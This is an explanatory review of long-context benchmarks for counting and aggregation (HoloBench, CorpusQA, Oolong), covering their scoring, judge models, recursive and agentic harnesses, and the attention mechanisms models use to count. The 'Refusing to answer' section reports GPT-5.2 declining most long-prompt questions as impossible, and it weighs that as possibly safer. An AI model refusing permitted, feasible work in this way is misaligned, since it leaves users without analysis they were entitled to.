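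*Holistic Reasoning with Long-Context LMs* also says in its abstract that finding maxima and minima is hard for RAG but easy for models that have the full text. The paper doesn't break down its RAG results by question type, so it gives no figures for this, but the claim is plausible. In 2020, Thorne and colleagues found that T5 did well on minimum and maximum questions when it received all 50 facts, but scored near zero when a keyword search chose the facts. The search returned nothing because a question like "Who is the oldest?" has no words in common with a fact like "John was born in 1962".

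Embedding models can match texts that share no words, but a search can still return only a limited amount of text. The limit in HoloBench's main RAG experiment was 2,000 tokens, so when 32,000 tokens are relevant, a search can return at most a sixteenth of them. If retrieval is unrelated to the values, as in the contracts example, the retrieved text includes the highest value at most about 6% of the time. RAG does even worse on counts, so maxima are hard for it only in comparison with reading everything.

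On 64,000-token texts that were half relevant, raising the retrieval limit from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens increased Llama 3.1 405B's score from 21.7 to 37.3, compared with 30.2 when it read the full text. With the higher limit, the search found 81% of the relevant text. But Maekawa and colleagues had created the texts, so they could set the limit to match the amount of relevant text. An operator with a real archive doesn't know that amount, and it is seldom as much as half of the archive.

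### CorpusQA: from real documents to a table

*CorpusQA* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with real PDFs about company finances, universities and property. The team, at Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, kept documents of at least 10,240 tokens that had plenty of tables and figures. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Qwen-Max extracted the value of each field, such as revenue, several times. The team accepted a value only if a clear majority of the readings agreed, and discarded any document with a field that had no majority. The English financial and property data came from sources that were already structured.

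The values went into one table, typically with a row for each company or university. People wrote question templates, and a language model reworded them to add variety. A model then translated each question into SQL, and the database computed the gold answer. The system being tested receives the full documents and has to find the values itself.

CorpusQA has 1,316 questions at three levels of difficulty. An easy question asks for the five universities with the highest total enrolment. A medium one asks which universities have a graduation rate above 90% and fewer than 5,000 undergraduates. A hard one asks which universities, among those that admit fewer than half of their first-year applicants, have a six-year graduation rate more than 15 percentage points above the average for that group. Lu and colleagues report scores by subject area but not by difficulty, so CorpusQA adds no evidence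 on whether counting questions are harder than maximum questions.

The questions come in four sets of 329, labelled 128K, 1M, 4M and 10M after the intended size of the corpus in tokens. The actual averages are 92,500, 905,000, 3.71 million and 7.84 million. Every document has at least 10,240 tokens, so corpora average at most about nine documents in the smallest set and at most about 765 in the largest.

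### Scores from 128,000 to 10 million tokens

Lu and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading Google model of 2025, in three set-ups. In the first, it received the whole corpus in its prompt. In the second, it worked as a memory agent, which reads the corpus piece by piece, updates a set of notes of fixed size after each piece, and answers from the notes alone. The third was ordinary RAG. The percentages of correct answers were:

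| Set | Full text | Memory agent | RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128K | 80.19 | 67.58 | 55.85 |
| 1M | 50.73 | 44.95 | 17.38 |
| 4M | too long | 22.14 | 2.43 |
| 10M | too long | 11.13 | 1.20 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest score on the 128K set, 82.02. Only two other models were tested on the 1M set with the full text. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 77.81 on the 128K set to 37.31 on the 1M set, and MiniMax-M1, an open Chinese model, fell from 71.02 to 11.63.

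As in HoloBench's second series, length and the number of relevant records grow together, so either could have caused the decline. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 80.19% on the 128K corpora to 51% on the 1M corpora, which are 9.8 times as long. If each answer required reading every document correctly, and reading errors were independent, the score would have fallen to about 0.802^9.8, or 12%. The decline may have been smaller because many questions can still be answered correctly when a document is misread, as is often true of a maximum or a short top-k list. The errors may also be concentrated in certain questions rather than spread evenly.

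Lu and colleagues recommend memory agents as the more robust design. The agent beat RAG at every size, but giving the model the full text worked better wherever it fitted in the prompt. The agent's fixed-size notes also suit some questions better than others. To find the five largest universities, the agent needs to carry only five names and numbers from one piece to the next. In the hard example, it can't tell which universities beat the average until it has read the last document, so it must keep every qualifying university's graduation rate in its notes or read the corpus twice.

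RAG's near-zero scores on the two largest sets partly reflect how Lu and colleagues configured it. On the 10M set, RAG retrieved fewer chunks than there were documents, which Lu and colleagues say made accurate answers impossible. But its score of 1.20% means about four of its 329 answers passed. Either a few questions didn't need every document, for example because the highest value was in a retrieved chunk, or some wrong answers were marked correct. The 1M result is better evidence against RAG because the retrieval limit didn't rule out success.

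People find these questions hard too. Lu and colleagues gave one expert 12 questions from each set, with 90 minutes for each question. The expert answered nine correctly on the 128K set, six on the 1M set and none on the larger two.

### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, scored much higher than instruction-tuned models, trained mainly to follow requests directly. On the 128K set, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B scored 78.08 and the instruction-tuned version scored 61.41.

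Those two versions were trained separately, so reasoning may not be the only difference between them. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its own models, gives a closer comparison on the 1M set, with reasoning on or off. The larger model, V4-Pro, scored 62.0 with maximum reasoning and 35.6 without any, while the smaller V4-Flash scored 60.5 with it and 15.5 without. Reasoning raised both models' scores and almost eliminated the gap between them, which fits HoloBench's finding that GPT-4o could rarely count or average without writing out the steps.

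DeepSeek also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 71.7 on the 1M set, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 53.8. The best published score on this set had risen 21 points since Gemini 2.5 Pro, although a different company ran the newer tests. Anthropic and Google have both released stronger models since then.

### What a database-made answer guarantees

Lu and colleagues describe their gold answers as 100% accurate. A database calculates without error, but the answers are correct only if the table matches the documents and the SQL matches the question.

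To check the table, Lu and colleagues had people review 1,000 extracted records from each of the two collections that relied on language models for extraction. The reviewers agreed with the models on 94.13% of the university records and 98.97% of the Chinese financial ones. A second group of reviewers examined the disagreements and decided that the models had been right every time. The paper doesn't say whether the second group knew which answers came from the models, but the table is probably very accurate.

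Part of that accuracy comes from discarding documents on which the models disagreed. Those are likely to be the most confusing ones, such as documents with several revenue figures or unclear units. A firm counting its contracts can't leave out the confusing ones, so CorpusQA's documents are probably easier to read than a typical archive.

Lu and colleagues do not report checking the SQL. One of their sample questions asks the model to compare average graduation rates at large and small universities, without defining "large". The SQL query needs some cut-off, and a model that chooses a different one can calculate correctly and still be marked wrong. Zhu and colleagues' example of "high-impact" authors has the same ambiguity.

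HoloBench avoids these two problems because its text comes from the table and Maekawa and colleagues wrote the questions and queries together. But the text is unnaturally tidy. They removed incomplete rows, replaced ID codes with names, and left out details that could conflict with the gold answer. No fact is split between pages, and units are consistent. A short script could turn the sentences back into a table. When the text was long, some of the models' replies included a recommendation to process it with a program.

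HoloBench therefore tests how well a model keeps track of records and calculates with them, and hardly tests reading. This makes its failures easier to interpret. When GPT-4o counts six airports instead of seven, unclear wording is unlikely to be the cause. The model also does not have to classify each item by its meaning, which is required in Oolong, a test of long prompts.

More natural text brings back the risk of wrong gold answers. Thorne and colleagues generated the sentences in their dataset with a language model instead of fixed templates, and two of the 50 they checked by hand misstated the underlying record. At that rate, a collection of 1,000 facts would have about 40 incorrect sentences, although a sample of 50 gives only a rough estimate.

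### Can the model judges be trusted?

HoloBench uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge. For each row of the gold answer, the judge gives 100% for an exact match, 50% for a partial match and 0% for no match, and the question's score is the average. Missing items lower the score but extra items don't, so if a question asks which footballers are shorter than 170 cm, a model can get full marks by listing every footballer in the text. Maekawa and colleagues found 93.8% agreement between the judge and people, but they checked only 20 questions.

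CorpusQA uses DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether a model's answer to a question is equivalent to the gold answer, with all three included in the prompt. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that a model judge is less predictable than fixed rules, but they report no comparison with human marking. Fixed rules could have marked much of the test, since every answer must be a number, a percentage, a short text or a list. Long lists are a particular concern because the judge has to compare them item by item, and overlooking an item is the kind of error the test is meant to detect.

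At least one other developer, Microsoft AI, has replaced this judge. In *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on its own reasoning model, it used GPT-5.4 for its "higher precision", which suggests that DeepSeek-V3 had accepted some wrong answers. With the new judge, MAI-Thinking-1 scored 82 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 79. Microsoft AI doesn't report how many verdicts changed or which of the four sets it used, so these scores can't be compared directly with the others.

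The damage from a careless judge depends on the true score. If t is the true share of correct answers, a the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and b the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

reported score = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a

If both error rates are 2%, a true score of 80% becomes 78.8% and a true score of 1% becomes about 3%. Errors of this size could not explain the gap between the memory agent's 44.95 and RAG's 17.38 on the 1M set, but they could account for all of RAG's 1.20 on the 10M set.

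## Oolong: counting when the whole text is in the prompt

When a model miscounts after a search, the search may have caused the error. Oolong, a test from Carnegie Mellon University, rules this out by putting the entire text in the prompt. HoloBench did this too, but its sentences were so regular that a script could have turned them back into a table. In Oolong, the model has to read and classify each item before counting it. Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) chose items that are easy to classify one at a time, so that a wrong total would suggest an error in counting rather than reading. They published the test in November 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026, and the scores below come from the revised version.

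### Text messages and dice rolls

The synthetic half, Oolong-synth, takes short texts from ten existing text-classification datasets, including spam and genuine text messages, news items on different topics, and positive and negative reviews. A program gives each text a date and a user ID, then adds texts until the prompt is about 95% of the chosen length. At 128K tokens, the prompt holds roughly 2,200 text messages or 330 film reviews. The prompt names the possible labels and the number of texts, but the model has to work out each text's label itself.

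The questions come in three groups. Counting questions ask which label is most common, or how many texts have a given label. User questions ask, for example, which user sent the most spam. Timeline questions ask whether a label was more common before a certain date than after it, or in how many months one label outnumbered another. There are 400 test questions at each input length, and the lengths double from 1,000 tokens to 4 million.

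One mislabelled text can make the gold answers to many questions wrong, so Bertsch and colleagues removed every text for which neither GPT-4.1 nano nor Llama 4 Maverick predicted the dataset's label. This removed at most 0.635% of any dataset. Many of the discarded labels were plainly wrong, such as "positive" for a complaint about an app that kept closing.

The other half, Oolong-real, uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a show in which players improvise a story in Dungeons & Dragons. An episode lasts four to five hours and averages 55,000 tokens, and a prompt contains between one and 24 episodes. The fans who run CritRoleStats recorded the dice rolls and spells in each episode by hand, and the gold answers come from their records. Typical questions are how many rolls an episode contains, how many spells a character cast, or which type of roll was the most common.

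Counting events in a conversation over a game is much harder than counting text messages. In one published excerpt, the players call out many numbers but make only seven rolls, one each to settle the order of turns. In another, a player rolls, learns that a rule cancels an expected advantage, takes the move back and rolls again, and the two rolls count as one.

Since the fans' figures are public, a model might have memorised them. To test this, Bertsch and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the episode numbers without the transcripts and asked each model 100 questions three times. The best of the nine runs got six of the 100 right, apparently by luck. On the World Cup questions, o3 scored 0.71 from memory.

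### Partial credit for near misses

Answers that are labels, dates, users or comparisons score 1 if they match the gold answer exactly and 0 otherwise. For a number, if y is the gold answer and ŷ is the model's,

score = 0.75^|y − ŷ|

A count that is off by one scores 0.75, by two 0.56, by five 0.24 and by ten 0.06. This is more lenient than GlobalQA, which marks 13 and 500 as equally wrong when the answer is 12. Unlike AggBench's normalised error, however, Oolong's score does not adjust for the size of the count. An answer of 49 when the true count is 50 and an answer of 784 when it is 800 are both 2% too low, but the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.01.

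Longer prompts have larger counts, so a model with a constant percentage error would still lose points as the text grew. The scoring rule therefore causes some of the decline reported below, but probably not most of it, because the answers to many questions are labels, users or dates rather than counts.

Many questions are also easy to guess. Five of the eight datasets in the final test have only two labels, so a random guess picks the more common label half the time. Bertsch and colleagues' random baseline picks from the valid choices when a question has a fixed set, and otherwise picks a date or user from the text. For a count, it guesses the number of texts divided by the number of labels. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 13.11 on the synthetic half, which is below this baseline.

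### Scores by length

These are some of the results out of 100, all for models released in 2025:

| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.94 | 81.94 | 62.42 | 64.71 | 54.07 |
| GPT-5 | 85.56 | 76.12 | 46.36 | 58.74 | 36.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.43 | 55.67 | 48.02 | 50.58 | 26.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.13 | 56.83 | 25.06 | 60.04 | 47.07 |
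| GPT-5-nano | 70.96 | 47.81 | 39.31 | 43.09 | 23.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.80 | 47.32 | 23.10 | 45.67 | 25.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13.94 | 12.91 | 11.87 | 47.85 | 20.81 |

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to score above 50 at 128K. GPT-5's lower score was not due to lack of space, since its context window of 272,000 tokens is twice as long as the longest prompt in the synthetic columns.

At similar lengths, GPT-5 scored about the same on the two halves, with 61.24 on 64K tokens of short texts and 58.74 on one transcript. Other models scored very differently on the two. DeepSeek-R1 did worse than guessing on the short texts but beat GPT-5-nano on one transcript. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about half as high as GPT-5 on 128K tokens of short texts but well above it on three transcripts. A difference in counting ability is unlikely to explain this, because DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often gave no answer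 on the short texts.

### What happens when the labels are supplied

Bertsch and colleagues separated labelling from counting by printing the correct label beside every text, so the model only had to find the relevant texts and count them. This raised scores by 0.79 to 10.9 points across four models. The gain was no larger for GPT-5-nano than for GPT-5, and it did not grow steadily with input length, as it would if labelling mistakes were accumulating.

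Bertsch and colleagues conclude that aggregation is the bottleneck. At 128K, GPT-5 scored more than 50 points below full marks, so mislabelling probably accounts for only a small part of its losses. But the average gain understates the gain on questions that depend on labels, because it includes questions that don't, such as "Which user is represented most often?", which can be answered from the user IDs alone. "Aggregation" here covers everything after labelling, including picking out the right users or dates, keeping the tally, and producing an answer at all.

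A similar experiment on the transcripts gave a similar result. Some questions need knowledge of the game, such as which spells are cantrips (the simplest kind). When the prompt included a list of spell levels or roll types, GPT-5's score on single episodes rose by 3.51 points to 62.25, and Claude Sonnet 4's rose by 2.57 to 53.15.

### More reasoning and more searching

On short prompts, GPT-5-nano did better with its reasoning effort set to "high" than to "low". Beyond 64K tokens the difference almost vanished, and at 256K the model did slightly worse on "high". Bertsch and colleagues suggest that extra effort makes the model more likely to write out a label for every text, which is practical only when there is room for all the labels.

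This seems to conflict with the CorpusQA results, where reasoning greatly improved DeepSeek's V4 models on corpora of about 900,000 tokens. The number of items may explain the difference. A CorpusQA corpus of that size has at most about 90 documents, so a model can write down a value for each one, while an Oolong prompt a seventh as long can contain 2,200 text messages.

Among prompts of the same length, Gemini 3 Pro's answers tended to be worse when it reasoned for longer. Harder questions probably lead to both longer reasoning and more mistakes, so this doesn't show that longer reasoning made the answers worse.

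GPT-5 scored lower when it searched the transcripts than when it read them in full. Bertsch and colleagues gave it a keyword search over individual lines of dialogue and the ability to run code, with a limit of five steps. Its score was 16.15 points lower than with full reading on one transcript, and 17.67 points lower on two. Five steps is a tight limit for an episode with dozens of relevant moments, so an agent allowed more steps might do better.

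### Running out of tokens

Reasoning models have a limit on how much they can write before they must answer. At 256K tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro hit this limit and returned nothing for 64.0% of the synthetic questions, even though the prompts took up a quarter of its context window. An empty reply scores zero, so the model could score at most 36 on these questions. Gemini 3 Pro failed in the same way on 45% of questions at 256K but on only 11.8% at 512K, and Bertsch and colleagues can't explain the improvement. Neither model had this problem on the transcripts, where fewer lines are relevant.

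The extreme case is Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small open model that nearly always used its full 256,000-token output limit without giving an answer and scored 0.00 at every length. The version without long reasoning scored 55.81 at 8K.

In a sample of 2,400 replies from DeepSeek-R1, 56.3% gave no answer and 75.7% broke off in mid-sentence. About a quarter included discussion of whether the task was possible. Bertsch and colleagues attribute these failures to the model's tendency to classify every text before identifying the relevant ones.

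The published example suggests another cause, which is that the service running DeepSeek-R1 cut off its replies early. The prompt had 21 pairs of sentences, and the reply stopped at the twentieth, after what looks like a few thousand tokens at most. Reasoning models can normally write far more than that. If the replies were cut off, the model's scores of 12 to 14 are weak evidence about how well it counts.

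### Refusing to answer

Some models decline instead, telling the user that the task is impossible or impractical. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5 and does very well on OpenAI's own test of finding repeated items in long conversations, but it did much worse on Oolong, largely because it refused so often. At 256K, GPT-5 attempted 83% of the questions and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 attempted 32% and got 52.8% of those right. Multiplying these out gives the overall rates:

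| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 36.9% | 46.1% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.9% | 15.1% | 68% |

GPT-5 gave more than twice as many right answers as GPT-5.2 and about three times as many wrong ones. Oolong gives zero for both a refusal and a wrong label, so GPT-5 scores higher. Someone who acts on the answers may still be better off with GPT-5.2. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. Per 100 questions, GPT-5 is then worth 36.9 − 46.1c and GPT-5.2 is worth 16.9 − 15.1c, so GPT-5.2 is ahead once c exceeds about 0.65. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (c = 1), GPT-5's total is negative, which makes using it worse than not asking.

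By that standard GPT-5.2 is often the safer model, but its refusals don't seem to be concentrated on the questions it would get wrong. If they were, its success rate on the rest would be much higher. If GPT-5 had answered only a random 32% of the questions, it would have got about 14% of the whole set right and 18% wrong, which is close to GPT-5.2's record. With 400 questions, the gap between 52.8% and 44.5% could also be due to chance. An answer from GPT-5.2 at this length is almost as likely to be wrong as right, so neither model is reliable here.

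### Could a program do the counting?

One objection to the synthetic half is that nobody needs to count this way, because a program could send each text to a model separately, store the labels, and count them. Each prompt would be short, and the arithmetic would be exact.

Bertsch and colleagues accept that this would work in theory, but reply that it would also work on many other tests. In tests that hide one sentence in a long text, for example, a program could ask about each sentence in turn. They also argue that ordinary users upload a file, ask a loosely worded question and seldom split the task up. The transcripts are also harder to split, because a line such as "Still 17 plus six" makes sense only in context.

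The first reply shows only that other tests share the weakness. The second is a good reason to measure what a model does with a long prompt, but a developer can have the program run when a user uploads a file, without the user knowing. The third is the strongest, though it applies only to the transcripts.

The program would not get full marks either. If a model has a 99% chance of labelling each message correctly, then among 1,000 spam and 1,000 genuine messages it will, on average, miss ten spam messages and count ten genuine ones as spam. These errors cancel out on average but seldom exactly, so the expected score for the count is about 0.46. They would be much less likely to change the answer to a question about which label is more common, unless the two were nearly tied.

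### Recursive language models

In December 2025, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model write that program itself. Their method keeps the long text out of the model's prompt and stores it as a variable in a Python session. At the start, the model sees the question, the length of the text and instructions for reaching it. It then works in a loop:

1. The model writes some code, for example to print the first few lines or split the text into batches.
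2. The session runs the code and shows the model a shortened version of whatever it prints. Full results stay in variables.
3. The code can call a language model on any piece of the text, including from inside a loop.
4. When the model has stored a final answer, the process stops.

For a question about spam, the code might cut the text into batches of 50 messages, have a second model label each batch, collect the labels in a list and count them. A few lines of code can launch thousands of these calls, whereas most earlier agents had to write out each request to another model one by one. The called models can also have their own Python sessions and call further models, and the "depth" is the number of levels of calls allowed.

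Zhang and colleagues tested this on 50 Oolong questions with prompts of 131,000 tokens. All 50 came from one dataset, in which the short texts are themselves questions and the six labels describe the kind of answer each text calls for, such as a place or a number. GPT-5 was the main model and called the cheaper GPT-5-mini. They also tested Qwen3-Coder-480B, an open model from 2025.

| Set-up | GPT-5 | Average cost with GPT-5 | Qwen3-Coder |
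|---|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 44.0 | $0.14 | 36.0 |
| Text in a variable, no calls to a model | 36.0 | $0.37 | 43.5 |
| Depth 1 | 56.0 | $0.43 | 48.0 |
| Depth 2 | 56.5 | $1.10 | 26.0 |
| Depth 3 | 58.0 | $0.51 | 32.0 |

Being able to run code did not by itself improve GPT-5's score. Without another model to call, it had to rely on keywords, and no keyword shows that "What's the Olympic motto?" calls for a description. When the code could call a model, GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than with the plain prompt. The size of this gain is uncertain because it amounts to about six questions, and Oolong's design means that the 50 questions concern only two long texts.

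Greater depth hurt Qwen3-Coder, which often made syntax errors that spread to the calls below. Without an extra instruction to limit its calls, it also made thousands of them for simple tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink*, which repeated the experiments with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2 in 2026, also warned of redundant calls and long delays.

A score of 56 is still low for a method that could label every text separately. The score depends heavily on how the model first decides to split up the task. Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples in the instructions improved this choice, even when the examples were unrelated to Oolong.

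The method did far better than GPT-5 alone on a harder variant that Zhang and colleagues wrote, in which the answer is a list of *pairs* of items that meet a condition. With 32,000 tokens of text, GPT-5 alone had an F1 of 0.1 out of 100. With recursive calls, it reached 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. A program can loop through every pair, which is impractical for a model working in running text.

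Zhang and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, propose that splitting helps because each call resembles the short tasks in the model's training, however long the whole text is.

### Scores from 2026

Later papers report larger gains from systems based on the same idea. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) used 199 synthetic questions on texts of 1,000 to 4 million tokens. GPT-5 scored 59.22 with the full text in the prompt and 81.36 with the recursive system, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.77 with the same system. Four of the 13 text lengths exceed GPT-5's context window, so part of its gain comes from texts that could not fit in the prompt. Training also helps. In *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026), a fine-tuned open model much smaller than the leading commercial ones scored below GPT-5.4 on short texts but matched it on texts longer than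 40,000 tokens.

The newest model with published Oolong scores is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *LongHarness Bench*, tested it in September 2026 on 50 synthetic questions at 128K:

| Set-up | Correct | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Whole text in the prompt | 64% | $0.686 |
| Agent with search by meaning | 70% | $0.751 |
| OpenCode, a coding agent | 74% | $2.08 |
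| Recursive language model | 78% | $3.70 |
| mini-swe-agent, a coding agent | 86% | $0.217 |

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, still got roughly a third of the questions wrong when it read the text directly. It did about as well as Gemini 3 Pro had in the main results and probably better than GPT-5, though the sample is small.

Mini-swe-agent had the best score and the lowest cost. It keeps the text in a file and works on it with short scripts. At the prices Pham and colleagues list, $0.217 pays for at most 54,000 tokens of new text, so on average the model can have read only about half of the prompt. It presumably left much of the work to its scripts. That is enough for some questions, because half of the templates in the user group concern only user IDs, and some timeline questions concern only dates. A short script can answer these perfectly without interpreting the messages. The 86% is therefore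 a fair measure of how well the agent answers Oolong's questions, but it overstates how well the agent can classify and count 2,000 texts.

Pham and colleagues also wrote a task that is harder to divide into parts. The prompt contains about 120,000 tokens of passages about 160 people, and the model must name the five who meet every condition in a list. The evidence about each person is scattered, much as a contract might give its value on page 1 and its governing law on page 30. Many people meet all the conditions but one, and some passages are decoys, such as one that mentions a watermelon-scented candle when the condition is that the person enjoys fruit. GPT-5.6 Sol named exactly the right five 58% of the time when it read the whole prompt, 44% when it used recursive calls, and 42% when it used mini-swe-agent.

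## How a language model counts records it has been given

Oolong shows that models miscount even when the whole text is in the prompt, but its scores don't show what goes wrong inside the models. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B, as they counted. When the models answered immediately, they relied on an imprecise summary of all the records together. When they listed the records first, they looked up each one individually and took the count mainly from the list.

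### Records scattered through essays

Each test passage consists of essays by the investor Paul Graham, with short records inserted between the sentences. A typical record is "In the 2024 city score audit, Seoul received a score of 86." Every record uses the same wording but names a different city. The model has to say how many such records the passage contains.

Shan and colleagues tested how accurately 12 models counted 1 to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. Each model answered in two ways, giving only the number or reasoning in writing first. When models gave only the number, median accuracy in the shortest passages was 100% with three records, 30% with ten and zero with twenty. Averaged over all counts and lengths, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 45.3% to 96.5%, and Gemma-4-E4B's from 29.2%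 to 79.4%.

Two extra tasks used passages of about 10,000 tokens with ten records, each of which also had a category, city or flower. One task was to give the kth record in the passage, and the other was to count the records in one category. Accuracy on 300 questions per task was:

| Task | Model | Direct answer | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| kth record | Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | 97.7% |
| kth record | Gemma-4-E4B | 26.3% | 78.0% |
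| Count in a category | Qwen3-8B | 32.3% | 96.0% |
| Count in a category | Gemma-4-E4B | 30.3% | 61.7% |

The direct answers were not much more accurate than guessing. Naming one of the ten records at random would be right 10% of the time. The category counts were 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 equally often, so always giving the same one of these numbers would be right 20% of the time. Neither task resembles a maximum or top-k question, because k is a position in the passage and no question compares the records' scores.

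### How attention heads fetch records

Both models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and update the vectors in a series of layers, 36 in Qwen3-8B and 42 in Gemma-4-E4B. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. For each token, a head assigns the earlier tokens weights that add up to 1 and retrieves the weighted average of their information.

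Qwen3-8B has 1,152 attention heads. According to *DySCO* (2026), typically fewer than 5% of a model's heads are retrieval heads, which specialise in copying material from earlier in the text.

To study direct answers, Shan and colleagues supplied the word "Total:" and recorded what the heads attended to just before the number. Some heads spread their attention over most of the records at once. If p_j is the share of a head's record-directed attention that goes to record j, and there are N records, then

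coverage = exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j) / N

Coverage is 1 if every record gets equal attention and 1/N if one of the N records gets all of it. It averaged about 0.8 for the selected heads in both models, so these heads spread their attention over most of the records.

However, the information they fetched was imprecise. The vector at the end of each record partly encodes how many records have appeared so far. Shan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read that number from the vector, and it was right only 46% of the time for Qwen and 40% for Gemma, compared with 10% by chance.

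They then changed the models' internal vectors to see which parts affected the answer. They replaced the records with ordinary text and copied the original records' vectors back in. Copying them in at the first layer reduced the error by about half the true count. Copying them in after layer 23 in Qwen or layer 18 in Gemma had almost no effect, which suggests that later layers no longer needed the vectors at the records.

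Switching off the 32 heads in Qwen with the broadest attention to records changed its answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers. The corresponding figures for six heads in Gemma were 24.7% and 6.0%.

Finally, they copied the vector at "Total:" from one prompt into another with a different count. When they did this in the last layer, the model almost always gave the first prompt's number. That layer feeds directly into the output, so this result was close to guaranteed and adds little to the evidence from switching off heads.

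### What changes when the model writes a list

With reasoning on, the models usually listed the records before giving a total. Just before a model wrote each new item, certain attention heads focused on the next record in the passage. In one Qwen example, about 90% of the attention a head gave to records went to the correct next record at each of three steps.

Switching off 128 such heads in Qwen raised its failure rate at listing the next record by 60 percentage points, and switching off six in Gemma raised it by 80. Switching off random heads instead raised the rate by 10 points in Qwen and 7 in Gemma. Qwen seems to have many substitutes for these heads, since it still listed the next record at least nine times out of ten with 64 of them off. In Gemma, only one of ten continuations was correct with a single head off. The extra tasks gave similar results. On the kth-record task, Qwen named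 the correct next city or flower 10.9% of the time with 128 of these heads off, compared with 98.1% with random heads off.

A model also has to keep its place in the list. To test this, Shan and colleagues used unnumbered lists and copied one item's vectors over those of the item before it. If the eighth item's vectors replaced the seventh's, for example, the model should skip the eighth record and list the ninth. Qwen skipped the record as expected in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21, and both nearly always continued correctly from there. When each item kept its own vectors, Qwen skipped a record in 0 trials and Gemma in 2. Copying in the opposite direction usually made the models repeat a record.

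Shan and colleagues interpret these vectors as an internal counter, but they acknowledge that the vectors also contain the record itself. The model may therefore be storing "the last city was Seoul" rather than "eight so far". In either case, an error at this point would cause the model to miss a record or count it twice.

Once the model had completed its list, erasing the original records from its vectors left accuracy unchanged, at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. Erasing the list instead reduced accuracy to 1% and 15%. A record that the model leaves off its list is therefore likely to be missing from the total too.

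One of the paper's comparisons overstates the difference between listing items and answering directly. The classifier identified an item's position correctly 98% of the time from Qwen's lists, against 46% for direct answers. But the 98% comes from 30 passages that Shan and colleagues selected because Qwen's lists were correct, complete and numbered. Across all the lists, the classifier was correct 59% of the time for Qwen and 72% for Gemma.

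Listing helped the models even with their reasoning mode off. When instructed to write bullet points before the total, Qwen produced a perfect list and total for 297 of 300 passages, and Gemma for 229. Shan and colleagues also trained two tiny transformers from scratch to count letters. The one that learned to list the letters first reached 95% accuracy, while the one that answered directly reached 21%.

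### Why a single pass blurs large counts

Attention computes averages, and an average doesn't directly reveal how many items went into it. Suppose a head gives equal weight to c matching items and none to anything else. Each item gets a weight of 1/c, and later parts of the network have to convert that weight back into c. Neighbouring counts differ by

1/c − 1/(c + 1) = 1/(c(c + 1))

The weights for counts of 2 and 3 differ by 1/6, but those for 20 and 21 differ by only 1/420. Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, prove that converting these weights into counts accurately takes a network component whose width grows in proportion to the length of the text. The alternative is to keep a separate tally for every token in the vocabulary, which requires vectors with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens.

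Shan and colleagues found similar crowding in the vectors behind direct answers. The distance between neighbouring counts from 8 to 10 was 6% of the distance from 1 to 3 in Qwen and 11% in Gemma. The 1/c rule would give about 3%. The resemblance fits the steep fall in accuracy as counts rise, but it doesn't prove that the models use this method.

The most general result in Yehudai and colleagues' paper concerns how often a text's last token occurred earlier in it. For some text with N earlier tokens, the error is at least

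N/2 − (H·K₁·K₂)^L · R / (m^(1/d) − 1)

Here L is the number of layers, H the number of heads in each layer, m the vocabulary size and d the dimension of the vectors. The theorem assumes that the input vectors have norm at most R, and that K₁ and K₂ limit how much the heads and the rest of each layer can amplify small differences.

The proof also relies on crowding. When many tokens share a limited space, two of them, A and B, must have similar vectors. The proof compares N copies of A followed by one more A with N copies of B followed by one A. The correct answers are N and 0, but the network receives almost the same vectors in both cases. If there is a limit to how much it can amplify the difference, at least one of its answers must be badly wrong once N is large enough.

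The worst error of any fixed network therefore eventually grows with the length of the text. But the theorem doesn't explain failures on ten records, because its bound doesn't rule out perfect counting in texts of any practical length. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 32 heads, so even with K₁, K₂ and R all equal to 1, the subtracted term exceeds 10^54.

Rounding is a more immediate problem in some texts. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers need glasses!* that when a text ends in a long run of one token, each added copy changes the final vector less, until the change is too small for the computer's limited precision to represent. In Gemma 7B, an older Google model, this nearly happened after about 50 repeated digits. The proof assumes that information about position fades with distance, and varied text such as Shan and colleagues' passages delays the effect.

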